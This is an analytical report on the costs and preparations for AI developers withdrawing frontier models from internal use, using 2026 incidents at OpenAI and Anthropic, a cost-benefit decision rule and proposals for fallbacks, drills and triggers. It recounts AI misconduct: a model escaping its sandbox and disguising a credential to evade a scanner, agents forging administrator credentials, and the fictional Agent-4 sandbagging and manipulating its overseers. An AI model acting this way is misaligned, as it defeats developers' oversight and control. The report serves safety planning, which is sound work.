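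The department was a customer, so its withdrawal differs from a developer's in two important ways. A customer can replace Claude with an equally advanced model from another company. A frontier developer could in principle do that too, but it would have to show its private code and research plans to a competitor. The department also had to move workflows between suppliers, which probably involves contracts and security approvals that a developer doesn't need when it switches between two of its own models. The months this took are therefore weak evidence of how long a developer would need, but they do show that moving the work can take far longer than revoking access.

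### How the cases compare

OpenAI's measures need two rows in a comparison, because the security incident and Astra's hacking skills led to different restrictions.

| | Notice | Fallback | Length | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training and code execution, from July 20 | None; OpenAI acted the day after the alert | A more restricted way of running code | Two weeks for the latest models intended for release, over five for the largest run | Work on many models |
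| OpenAI's Astra, from August 7 | Apparently none | Other OpenAI models | Many workloads still paused on August 18 | One unreleased class of model, outside high-security environments |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 12 | About 90 minutes | Opus 4.8 and other older models, perhaps including Mythos Preview | 14 days for foreign staff, 18 for the public | The two newest models |
| The Department of War's use of Claude, from February | Months | Other companies' models | Unfinished in mid-June | All of Anthropic's models |

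Both developers acted within hours or a day, which supports the view that switching a model off is the easy part of withdrawing it. Both kept working, with most of their other models still available. A developer can evidently survive a partial withdrawal if it has a decent fallback, even without time to prepare.

It's less clear that the companies lost little from these withdrawals. The most precise number, the 2% fall in GPUs, comes from the part of the work that is easiest to reassign. OpenAI's remark about great cost and delays suggests larger losses, but it covers the whole security overhaul, including engineering work the company would have had to do eventually. Anthropic could have lost anything from a few hours to several days of the company's output.

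Both developers also withdrew their models early, probably before staff had built much work around them. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, and OpenAI restricted Astra before releasing it.

No developer has yet had to remove all of its capable models (step 6). OpenAI came closest with its July pause in the research clusters, but it soon restored a limited way to run code. The worked example's estimate that a developer would lose about half its output without any AI is based on assumed inputs, and nothing in 2026 tested it.

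## How the cost affects the decision to halt

A developer that suspects a problem with one of its models has to weigh the harm that a halt might prevent against the output it would lose. In the simplest version of this decision, it should halt if

p × L > C

where p is the chance of harm that the halt would prevent, L is the size of that harm as the developer counts it, and C is the cost of the halt. In other words, p has to be higher than C/L.

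Suppose the harm would cost the developer 1,000 lab-days, or about four years of output. The 20-day halts in the worked example then have these thresholds:

| What staff work with during the halt | Cost of the halt (lab-days) | Chance of harm above which halting is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback model | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| No AI | 10.5 | 1.05% |
| No AI, and staff reach only 0.8 of their old output | 12.4 | 1.24% |

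A developer with a good fallback can therefore act on much weaker evidence. It should halt if the chance of preventing the harm is better than about 1 in 370 (0.27%), whereas a developer that would have to work without AI needs a chance better than about 1 in 95. These thresholds are as uncertain as the cost estimates they are based on. Adding one lab-day of transition work raises the first threshold to 0.37%, and using the Cobb-Douglas cost estimate of 6.8 lab-days raises it to 0.68%.

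The chance p that a halt prevents serious harm is usually much smaller than the chance that something is wrong with the model. Suppose the safety team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sabotaging its work and, if it is, a 5% chance that it will cause serious harm in the next 20 working days. If a halt would certainly prevent that harm, p is 0.5%. The developer should then halt if it has the fallback but keep using the model if it doesn't, even though the evidence is the same in both cases.

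The decision is harder if the fallback may have the same fault. If the older model might have been trained on the same bad data, so that switching to it removes only half of the danger, p for that switch falls to 0.25%, just under the threshold. Removing all AI would prevent the full 0.5%, well short of the 1.05% needed, so by its own calculation the developer should do nothing.

### Whose losses count

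Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company, and the developer may not count all of it. Suppose the harm to society as a whole is equivalent to losing 10,000 lab-days, and the developer bears a tenth of it. If p is 0.1%, the developer saves an expected 1 lab-day by halting with the fallback but loses 2.7, so it does not halt. For society, the expected saving is 10 lab-days, so the halt is clearly worthwhile despite the 2.7 lost.

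A company can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage its model does, and the victims of a cyberattack may never find out whose model was behind it. Managers who care about outsiders will consider more of the harm than the company would have to pay for, but nothing forces them to consider all of it.

A developer can also argue that halting would achieve little because other companies' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, calls this "marginal risk analysis". The argument makes sense for a public product, because a criminal who loses access to one model can often switch to another. The argument is much weaker for a model that might sabotage its own developer. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%. If one of them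 halts, that chance falls to 3.9%, so halting removes nearly all of that developer's 1% risk.

### Certain costs and ambiguous evidence

Everyone in the company notices the cost of a halt from the first day. If the halt prevents harm, nobody can be sure that the harm would have happened otherwise. Managers have to explain the loss if they halt for a false alarm, but they don't have to explain anything if they continue and get lucky.

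More testing doesn't always establish how risky a model is. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its assessment of biological weapons risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

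The people who judge the evidence often use the model themselves, which can affect their judgement even if they are honest. A researcher who has worked with a model for months has seen it behave well thousands of times, and may reasonably trust it more than an outsider would. But this experience is weak evidence about rare sabotage, which a capable model would try to hide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They may not use the model much, but they are responsible for the plans that a halt would disrupt.

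A halt can also take away the tools for investigating the fault. OpenAI reduced this problem in August by starting with safety and alignment work when it moved its work with Astra to more secure environments. Anthropic expects that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and warns that they could then manipulate the evidence.

### When catching the model is not enough

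Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, has argued since 2024 that developers might keep using a model even after catching it trying to escape. In Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, he distinguishes two kinds of reasons for doing so. A company might underrate the danger or care too much about what it would lose by stopping. Or it might have a defensible reason to continue, if the model would help it greatly reduce the danger from other developers' AI.

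Shlegeris guesses that a company that kept deploying a known schemer with mostly the same safeguards would take on further risk of one to five times what it had taken before the first catch. The further risk is limited because the company learns from each failed attempt what to look for, which helps it catch the next one. Suppose the earlier risk was 0.1%, and a halt would remove all of the further risk. Then p is between 0.1% and 0.5%. If L is 1,000 lab-days, a developer with the fallback might or might not halt, but one that would have to work without AI would keep the schemer running.

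Shlegeris doesn't recommend this. He thinks a reasonable company would at minimum disclose the evidence and stop virtually all use of every model at least as capable as the scheming one. It would resume only if independent experts without a conflict of interest thought resuming was the best way to reduce risk. That would take the decision away from people who want their tools back. However, a company would lose more by stopping a whole class of models than by replacing one, and Shlegeris doubts that companies would be this responsible.

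*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes such a decision in detail. A leading company, OpenBrain, relies on its model Agent-4 for research, cybersecurity and much of its daily operation. The previous model, Agent-3, then finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety research, as if they had been using some of their ability to underperform. Tools that inspect Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover, though each of these findings could have an innocent explanation.

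The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent successor. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, a committee of company and government representatives takes over the decision. The safety researchers argue that the entire project's dependence on Agent-4 is a reason to stop trusting it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the lead. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and better monitoring so that work can continue at almost full speed.

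In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear without removing the problem, and Agent-4 builds a successor that serves its own interests. The successor is so good at office politics that the committee never sees evidence that might lead it to call a halt. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

A scenario can't show how often real companies would choose either course. The ambiguity of the evidence and the closeness of the rival are invented, and they largely shape the committee's debate. But the story does show how a developer can have a fallback, a safety team asking to use it and an outside body with a say in the decision, and still continue.

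### How quickly rivals would catch up

In *AI 2027* the rival's progress is one of the main arguments against a halt. Its strength depends on how long the halt lasts and how much worse the fallback is. In the worked example, a developer loses 0.136 days of progress per working day with its fallback and 0.525 days without AI. If a rival normally moves at the same speed and doesn't halt, it catches up after roughly this many working days:

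| Lead over the rival | Developer uses its fallback | Developer uses no AI |
|---|---|---|
| One month (21 working days) | 150 | 40 |
| Two months (42 working days) | 310 | 80 |

A 20-day halt would therefore use up about an eighth of a one-month lead if the developer had the fallback, and half if it had no AI at all.

The calculation looks worse for OpenBrain, because Agent-4 has been producing years of progress in weeks. If going back to Agent-3 meant losing nearly all of that speed, a two-month lead would last little more than two months. The lead may also be shorter. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts two strong American competitors one month behind OpenBrain, because several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026.

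Competition is a weak reason to avoid a short halt with a good fallback, but a much stronger reason to avoid an open-ended one. The difference matters because a developer often can't know at the start how long the investigation will take.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Partly because of competition, it dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

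The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently voiced doubts that one company could slow down without regulation.

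Anthropic also cites the ambiguous test results and a political climate that favours growth over regulation, and it doubts that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The think tank RAND describes the highest level of security for model weights, which would have to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations involving highly capable models. In the first, it has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic needs time to match them. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is two months behind, as in *AI 2027*.

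Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not to let it interfere much with business plans.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, take a more favourable view of the change, although their first reaction was rather negative. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A real pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and a report that admits high risk while justifying deployment won't get the same reaction.

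Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and the old commitment had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only extreme emergencies. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about these limits than to retain a promise the company wouldn't honor. But if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, they think it should push harder for regulation.

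They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The same could happen with an internal halt. If everyone knows that a finding of misalignment means losing the model, the high cost may affect how people read the evidence as well as what they do about it. In terms of the decision rule, a high C can lower the developer's estimate of p.

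The February change isn't direct evidence that dependence prevents halts. Anthropic doesn't list its staff's reliance on Claude among its reasons, and the old commitment was mainly about building and deploying new models. Competition would have been a problem even if nobody at the company had used Claude.

### Why dependence can also favour halting

A developer that depends more on a model loses more by halting it, but the expected harm from the model can also be greater. If a model writes most of the company's code and helps train its successor, sabotage could do far more damage than if the model only answered questions. Anthropic's definition of "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets.

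If growing reliance doubles both the cost of a halt, from 2.7 to 5.4 lab-days, and L, from 1,000 to 2,000, the threshold stays at 0.27%. If only the cost doubles, the threshold rises to 0.54%, and if only L doubles, it falls to about 0.14%. Reliance therefore makes a halt harder to justify only if the cost grows faster than the expected harm. Nobody has measured which grows faster. The cost is probably easier for managers to see, because staff complain about lost tools immediately, while sabotage may stay hidden.

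Damage to a developer's own work, unlike damage to strangers, falls directly on the developer. If a model corrupts a company's training data, the company may have to repeat months of work. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to find out early whether they can trust a model, and that reason gets stronger the more they rely on the model.

Liability could bring the company's losses closer to society's. In the earlier example, the developer bore a tenth of a harm worth 10,000 lab-days. If the courts made it bear half, L would rise to 5,000 lab-days and the threshold for a halt with the fallback would fall from 0.27% to about 0.05%. A company would probably also fare worse in court if it had kept using a model after its own safety team warned against it in writing. But damages larger than a company can pay add little deterrence, and the company may expect to win its case.

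Reputation and staff pressure work faster than lawsuits. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo leads to subpoenas and a public backlash within weeks. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with most staff, gives them a way to report violations anonymously and promises not to stop them from raising safety concerns in public, so a decision to ignore a serious warning would be hard to keep quiet. Staff pressure can also work against a halt, because employees would lose their agents and those with shares in the company might worry about the value of those shares.

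### A model that OpenAI did withdraw

OpenAI has shown that a developer will sometimes take a useful model away from its own staff. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and OpenAI had given it to a limited number of staff under monitoring.

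During one evaluation, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. It had been told to post the results only on the company's internal chat, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a submission on GitHub. It spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, got out and posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

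OpenAI paused internal use because of incidents like these. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access for staff, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

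This is a counterexample to the idea that developers won't give up a capable model, as are the larger pauses after the Hugging Face break-in. But the model was in limited use, so withdrawing it probably caused the developer little disruption. It had also told its user that it was getting around the scanner. Shlegeris is concerned with a harder case, in which a model secretly works against a developer that uses it everywhere.

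### Calls to slow down

Leading figures at both companies now say the industry may have to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

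He is concerned partly because models are getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Newer models are better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. If this continues, developers will have less clear evidence when they decide whether to halt.

In the same essay, Pachocki says the strongest argument for quickly training smarter models is that people will need them for defence against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that the essay appeared three days after OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra. That timing doesn't make Pachocki insincere, since he may not make the final decision about how fast OpenAI goes. Axios' *Labs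 are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an "existential debate" inside the company over that question.

Anthropic made a different proposal in June. Co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, called for a way to slow or pause frontier development collectively (Quartz, 2026). According to The Decoder, Anthropic would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It says a single company could easily pause alone right away, but that this would achieve far less and mainly change who is in the lead.

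These proposals are mostly about training new models, so support for a slowdown doesn't show that a company would give up a model its staff rely on. A slowdown may even make the current model more valuable to them, since no replacement is coming.

### What a coordinated halt would still cost

If all frontier developers stopped using comparable models at the same time, none would fall behind the others, but each would still lose its own output. Suppose a developer that halts loses 2.7 lab-days of output and, if its rivals continue, also suffers a competitive disadvantage that it values at 5 lab-days. With L at 1,000, its threshold is 0.77% if it halts alone and 0.27% if it is sure its rivals have halted too. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that they are cheating, it expects to lose 1 lab-day to competition, and its threshold is 0.37%.

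A joint halt reduces the competitive disadvantage of stopping only to the extent that compliance can be verified. Anthropic admits that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Internal use would probably be even harder to check, because a developer serving millions of customers could run a banned model for its own researchers on the same kind of chips, and an inspector would have to tell the two uses apart.

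A joint halt would affect companies differently even if every company honored it. Suppose a leader and its rival normally progress at the same speed, but the rival relies less on its newest model. In a joint 20-day halt, the leader loses 2.7 days of progress and the rival loses 1 day. The leader's advantage shrinks by 1.7 days, compared with 2.7 if it had halted alone. The companies that depend most on their models would lose the most from an agreement, and they may well be the leaders.

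An agreement that covered only the most capable models could also shift competition to improving the next-best ones. When OpenAI restricted Astra, most of the computing power it had been using went to other models, and every developer could do the same under such an agreement. OpenAI suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to computing power under new controls.

An agreement would be difficult to reach. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes the proposal as extremely complex arms control that requires several well-funded companies in several countries to agree. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) rejects the reason for the proposal, disputing that AI systems improving their own software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. Someone who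 thinks p is close to zero has no reason to accept even the cost that would remain with coordination.

Coordination also works poorly in the most urgent cases. A developer that catches its own model hiding changes may need to withdraw it the same day, but its rivals have no such evidence about their own models and little reason to stop using them. If the developer waited for an agreement with them, the suspect model would keep running. With a good fallback, the developer could halt alone for a few weeks and keep most of its lead.

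## What keeps withdrawal feasible

A fallback model makes a halt less disruptive only if it works when the developer needs it. The developer has to keep it running until then, and staff have to know which tools and processes to switch over. Developers can arrange most of this in advance with ordinary engineering.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), the most detailed plan for withdrawing models, predates today's agents. It adapts incident response from cybersecurity to AI models that customers reach through a developer's interface. It describes five kinds of restriction: blocking or preselecting users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. Under this plan, the developer does most of the work before any incident, by setting thresholds for acting, naming the people who decide, and agreeing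 on fallbacks with customers for whom an interruption would be dangerous. A fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator.

Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, before many products relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to pull a model once it was built into many applications.

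Their plan protects customers from a sudden loss of service, but in an internal halt the developer's own staff lose the tool. Later proposals address internal use directly. Stix and colleagues recommend that staff rehearse incidents before they get access to a new system, and that companies prepare disaster resilience plans. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, recommend stronger security and more government visibility. Both proposals focus mainly on containing a dangerous system, and developers need further measures to keep working without it.

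### A fallback that is already running

Storing an old model costs almost nothing, but a stored model isn't ready for use. Engineers have to load it onto chips, connect it to the company's tools and check that it works with software written since its retirement. A developer can avoid this delay by keeping an old model running on reserved chips as a fallback.

How much a reserve slows research depends on its size. Suppose internal use of the newest model takes up 10% of a developer's chips, and the developer reserves another 10% for the fallback. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb for labour and computing power, research slows by 4.6%, which amounts to nearly 12 days in a year of 250 working days. Under the same rule, a 20-day halt with no AI at all would set research back by only about seven days, so the reserve would lose more time than it saved.

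A much smaller reserve is enough, because withdrawing the newest model frees the chips it was using. With 0.5% of its chips, the developer could keep the fallback working and serve the most urgent uses while the fallback expands onto the freed chips. Setting that 0.5% aside would slow research by about half a day a year.

Developers already have a partial fallback, because they keep selling older models. Opus 4.8 was still available to customers when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June. But if customers lose the newest model too, they will switch to the same older one at the same time as the developer's staff, who may have to compete with them for capacity. The public version of the older model also lacks the permissions and special variants that some internal work needs. For example, a safety team that tests with a helpful-only model needs a helpful-only version of the fallback.

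### Tools that work with either model

After the June order, the research firm Forrester advised companies that buy AI to prepare for another one. *Total Recall* recommends "abstraction layers", software that sits between a company's tools and the models and can redirect requests to a different model. An AI developer can do the same for its internal tools, so that engineers can switch models by changing one setting instead of hundreds of scripts.

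Changing the setting sends a tool's requests to the older model, but it doesn't ensure that the tool will work with that model. The tool may rely on the newest model's ability to read a very long file, or on instructions that the older model misinterprets. Each important tool therefore needs a set of tests that it passes with both models, and someone has to rerun them whenever the tool changes.

The larger drawback is that a tool built for two models can't take full advantage of the better one. If a developer required every tool to work equally well with the fallback, it would lose much of the benefit of the newer model. A more sensible policy would let tools do less with the fallback, as long as they still do the essential part. For example, an agent that normally builds a whole feature might write one function at a time during a halt.

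### A register of what calls the model

Forrester also recommends listing every workflow tied to a single model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the June order, explains that searching for the model's name can miss some uses, because the same model may have several aliases, some tools automatically adopt the latest model, and routing rules may keep sending requests to a model the company thinks it has stopped using. The firm advises checking test systems as well as live ones, and recording when access ended and which model took over.

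The job is harder inside a frontier developer. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems in which one AI model decides which others to call, so the person who started a task may not know which model did it. A register based on staff memory would miss such calls. Access logs would catch them but don't show who relies on the results, so each owner has to add that information.

A register for a hypothetical developer might begin like this:

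| Process | Owner | Longest tolerable outage | Fallback | If no model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Head of developer tools | One working day | Previous model, with fewer agents per person | Staff write urgent fixes themselves |
| Monitoring of training runs | Head of training | 30 minutes | Previous model, with an engineer on call | The run saves its state and pauses |
| RL graders | Head of reinforcement learning | Three days | Previous model, after it has regraded a sample of old answers | The run stays paused |
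| Security response | Head of security | 15 minutes | Another organisation's model, on isolated company hardware | People follow a written procedure |

The times are invented, but they illustrate that the largest loss isn't always the most urgent to fix. Losing the coding agents would probably reduce output the most, yet little would break in the first few hours. Replacing the graders can wait longest, because a paused training run can resume from its saved state, whereas continuing with a badly matched grader would train the model to do the wrong things.

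The idea of keeping a fallback model for security response comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own hardware. With it, staff worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. Refusals are less of a problem for an AI developer, which can switch off its own model's filters. But a developer shouldn't rely on its own model to investigate an attack if that model is behind it.

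Financial regulation offers an analogy for both the register and the fallbacks. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical functions, they also need documented and tested exit plans that identify alternatives and explain how to switch to them. An AI developer withdrawing its own model has no supplier to leave, but it needs similar information about where the model is used, what could replace it and how to make the switch.

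A register can go out of date within weeks if staff set up new agents every day. The developer could prevent this by refusing model access to any process without a current entry. Staff would find that annoying, and some would probably run new work through a process that already has an entry. No frontier developer appears to have announced such a register, though OpenAI must at least have had a list of the workloads in its research clusters this summer, since it cleared them one by one.

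### Access controls that can remove one use

If a developer can only switch a model off for everyone, it has to accept all the disruption of a full withdrawal to fix a narrow problem. Anthropic was in this position with its customers in June. Forrester notes that companies find it far easier to control access for their own employees. For internal use, the developer could give each team and each automated process its own credential, then cancel only the ones it needs to.

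Organisations outside the frontier labs already restrict AI systems in this selective way. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to real AI incidents, including limiting a system to lower-risk work and pausing it only in certain regions. OpenAI did something similar internally when it restricted Astra in August.

Selective controls also let a developer keep the model available to the people investigating it. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the risk of leaving some access open with a fictional case in which a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. The company cuts off everyone except a few essential customers, but the hijacking continues through those customers' accounts, and the security team has to shut the model down completely.

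Cancelling credentials also does little against a model that can forge them. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key for the service that supplied software packages and used it to forge administrator credentials. To stop such a model, a developer needs a way to cut power or network access to the machines running it, using controls the model can't reach. OpenAI has since reduced "standing privileges", the permissions that accounts hold all the time. This makes a break-in harder but requires staff to request permissions more often.

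### Days without the newest model

The surest way to test a fallback is to use it. If the developer in the worked example ran on its fallback for four days a year, it would lose 4 × 0.136, or about half a lab-day, not counting losses from the transition. That is roughly 0.2% of a year's output.

Switching into and out of a drill can take more working time than the drill itself. The first two rows below use the earlier assumption that each switch loses half a working day.

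| How the developer arranges the four days | Lower output (lab-days) | Transition (lab-days) | Total (lab-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block of four days, half a day lost each way | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Four separate days, half a day lost each way | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Four separate days, one hour lost each way | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Separate days are practical only once switching is quick, so it makes sense to start with one block and fix whatever slows the switch. The developer could also begin with a few teams, which would be less disruptive but would miss failures that spread between teams, such as agents that have to stop because another team's monitoring is down.

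A drill would also let the developer estimate the gap between its two newest models, though a one-day drill would probably underestimate it because people can postpone the hardest work. For the same reason, an unexpected drill is more informative than one that staff have prepared for.

Software companies have long used deliberate outages, a useful analogy for withdrawing AI models. Many of Google's systems relied on an internal service called Chubby, which failed so rarely that engineers built software as though it never would. Google began taking Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised, so engineers discovered unwise dependencies soon after someone introduced them. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond.

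Replacing a server is simpler than replacing a model, because the new server does exactly what the old one did. After a switch to a fallback model, every process might keep running but produce worse results. During a drill, staff therefore have to compare the quality of the results as well as check that nothing has crashed. No frontier developer has publicly described holding such drills.

### People who can run critical systems unaided

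A drill with the fallback doesn't prepare a developer to lose all its agents. To prepare for that, the developer needs some people who can still do the essential work by hand, but not everyone has to stay in practice.

Suppose a developer with 2,000 technical staff has 40 of them work without AI one day a month, operating the training clusters and handling simulated security problems. This takes 480 person-days a year. At the worked example's loss of 0.525 person-days of output per day without AI, the developer gives up about 250 person-days of output, only an eighth of a lab-day. The 40 should practise on current systems and look for faults that colleagues have planted, because diagnosing errors is the skill that suffered most in the Trio study.

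These people could keep a cluster running or stop it safely, but they couldn't do the work of thousands of agents. Hugging Face's investigation would have taken days by the usual methods, which is a long time with an attacker still in the network. Staff are also hard to keep in this role, since many programmers dislike working without AI. A company that treats the practice days as a chore for junior employees would soon have nobody good at working unaided.

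### Slack in plans

OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release was "a certain number of weeks" late because of the pause after the Hugging Face incident and extra time spent on safety. A company that has promised a fixed release date is under more pressure to end such a pause early.

The slack a developer needs depends on what it is preparing for. To withstand a permanent return to the fallback, it would have to plan all projects at the fallback's speed, allowing about 116 days for a project that would otherwise take 100. To withstand a single 20-day halt, it would have to add less than three days to most projects, but the full 20 to a training run that only the newest model can monitor.

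Slack doesn't necessarily reduce output, because staff keep working and can finish early if nothing goes wrong, though the developer gives up the advantage of announcing an earlier date. The usual problem is that managers fill spare time in a schedule with another project. A developer could guard against this by putting the slack in the dates it promises to customers and investors, while teams work to earlier internal deadlines.

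### Triggers and a decision-maker

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that the industry's safety frameworks lack clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A developer can set these thresholds before any model is under suspicion, when nobody is yet defending a tool they want to keep.

The register helps here by supplying the costs used in the decision rule. Nobody can measure a probability precisely enough to apply a threshold like 0.27% directly, so the developer has to translate the threshold into observable events. For example, it might decide that a model caught hiding a change to a file loses permission to edit files, and that a model caught disabling a monitor loses all internal access until the decision-maker has reviewed the case.

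OpenAI has published the clearest rules of this kind, including its 30-minute limit for dismissing the most serious alerts. It is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. In its 2025 policy, since replaced, Anthropic committed to having a Responsible Scaling Officer and to developing internal procedures for incidents.

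O'Brien and colleagues suggest that several people could have the authority to stop a model, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can halt it by pulling a cord. In their fictional hijacking case, the chief executive and the head of information security are asleep when the team on duty finishes its analysis at 5 a.m. The team leader shuts the model down without waking them, as the plan allows. Restarting should be harder than stopping. When drug companies paused COVID-19 vaccine trials after a participant fell ill, independent safety boards investigated before recommending whether to resume. An AI developer could similarly require that someone whose own work doesn't depend on the model approve a restart.

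Sensitive triggers produce false alarms, but the developer loses little work if it can limit each restriction to a small part of the company. Suppose 100 false alarms a year each put 1% of the company on the fallback for a day. The developer would lose about 0.14 lab-days, plus up to one lab-day for transition. If each alarm moved the whole company to the fallback, the loss would be 100 times as large. A developer with good access controls can therefore act on weaker evidence.

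In a crisis, the people in charge may prefer to improvise even when they have a good plan that they helped write. Bank resolution plans offer an analogy. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made large banks plan how they could fail in an orderly way without a public rescue. In 2016, US regulators found the plans of five of the country's eight largest banks not credible and made the banks fix the problems, so outside review can improve such plans. But when Credit Suisse was collapsing in 2023, the Swiss authorities set aside the resolution plan they had prepared and arranged a takeover by UBS.

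### When the fallback has the same flaw

The previous model is the obvious fallback, because staff know it and their tools worked with it until recently. But the two models may share graders as well as training data. If the newest model learned to cheat because a grader rewarded cheating, the older one may have learned to cheat too.

The problem in the July incident extended beyond one model. OpenAI's internal prototype was behind most of the break-in, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, also reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data to a public page. Replacing the prototype with Sol would therefore not have made the tests safe. O'Brien and colleagues allow for this in their plan, under which a developer may also have to withdraw an earlier version if it is unclear whether that version is any safer.

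The previous model may even have corrupted its successor's training, which Acharya and Delaney call "successor sabotage". In that case, a developer that noticed strange behaviour in the newest model and went back to the previous one would be returning its work to the model that corrupted the training.

If a developer records which data, graders and other models went into each model it trains, then when it finds a flaw, it can look up which older models might share the cause. It can also turn each incident into a test and run that test on the fallback model before relying on it. These tests work best for behaviour that is easy to provoke. A model whose flaws are well hidden could pass and still have them.

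The decision rule gives a rough estimate of how much a shared flaw matters. If there is a 50% chance that the predecessor has the same flaw, the threshold for a 20-day halt doubles to about 0.55%. An unrelated model might have only a 10% chance of sharing the flaw but be weaker, speeding up the same 60% of the work threefold instead of fourfold. A halt with that model loses 4.2 lab-days of output instead of 2.7, but it is still the better choice because its threshold is only 0.46%. The predecessor is the better choice if its chance of sharing the flaw is below about 41%.

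A fallback of different origin brings problems of its own:

| Fallback | What it might share with the withdrawn model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The predecessor | Data, graders and training methods | The flaw itself |
| A second in-house model, trained separately | Training software and some of the staff's assumptions | The cost of training and maintaining it |
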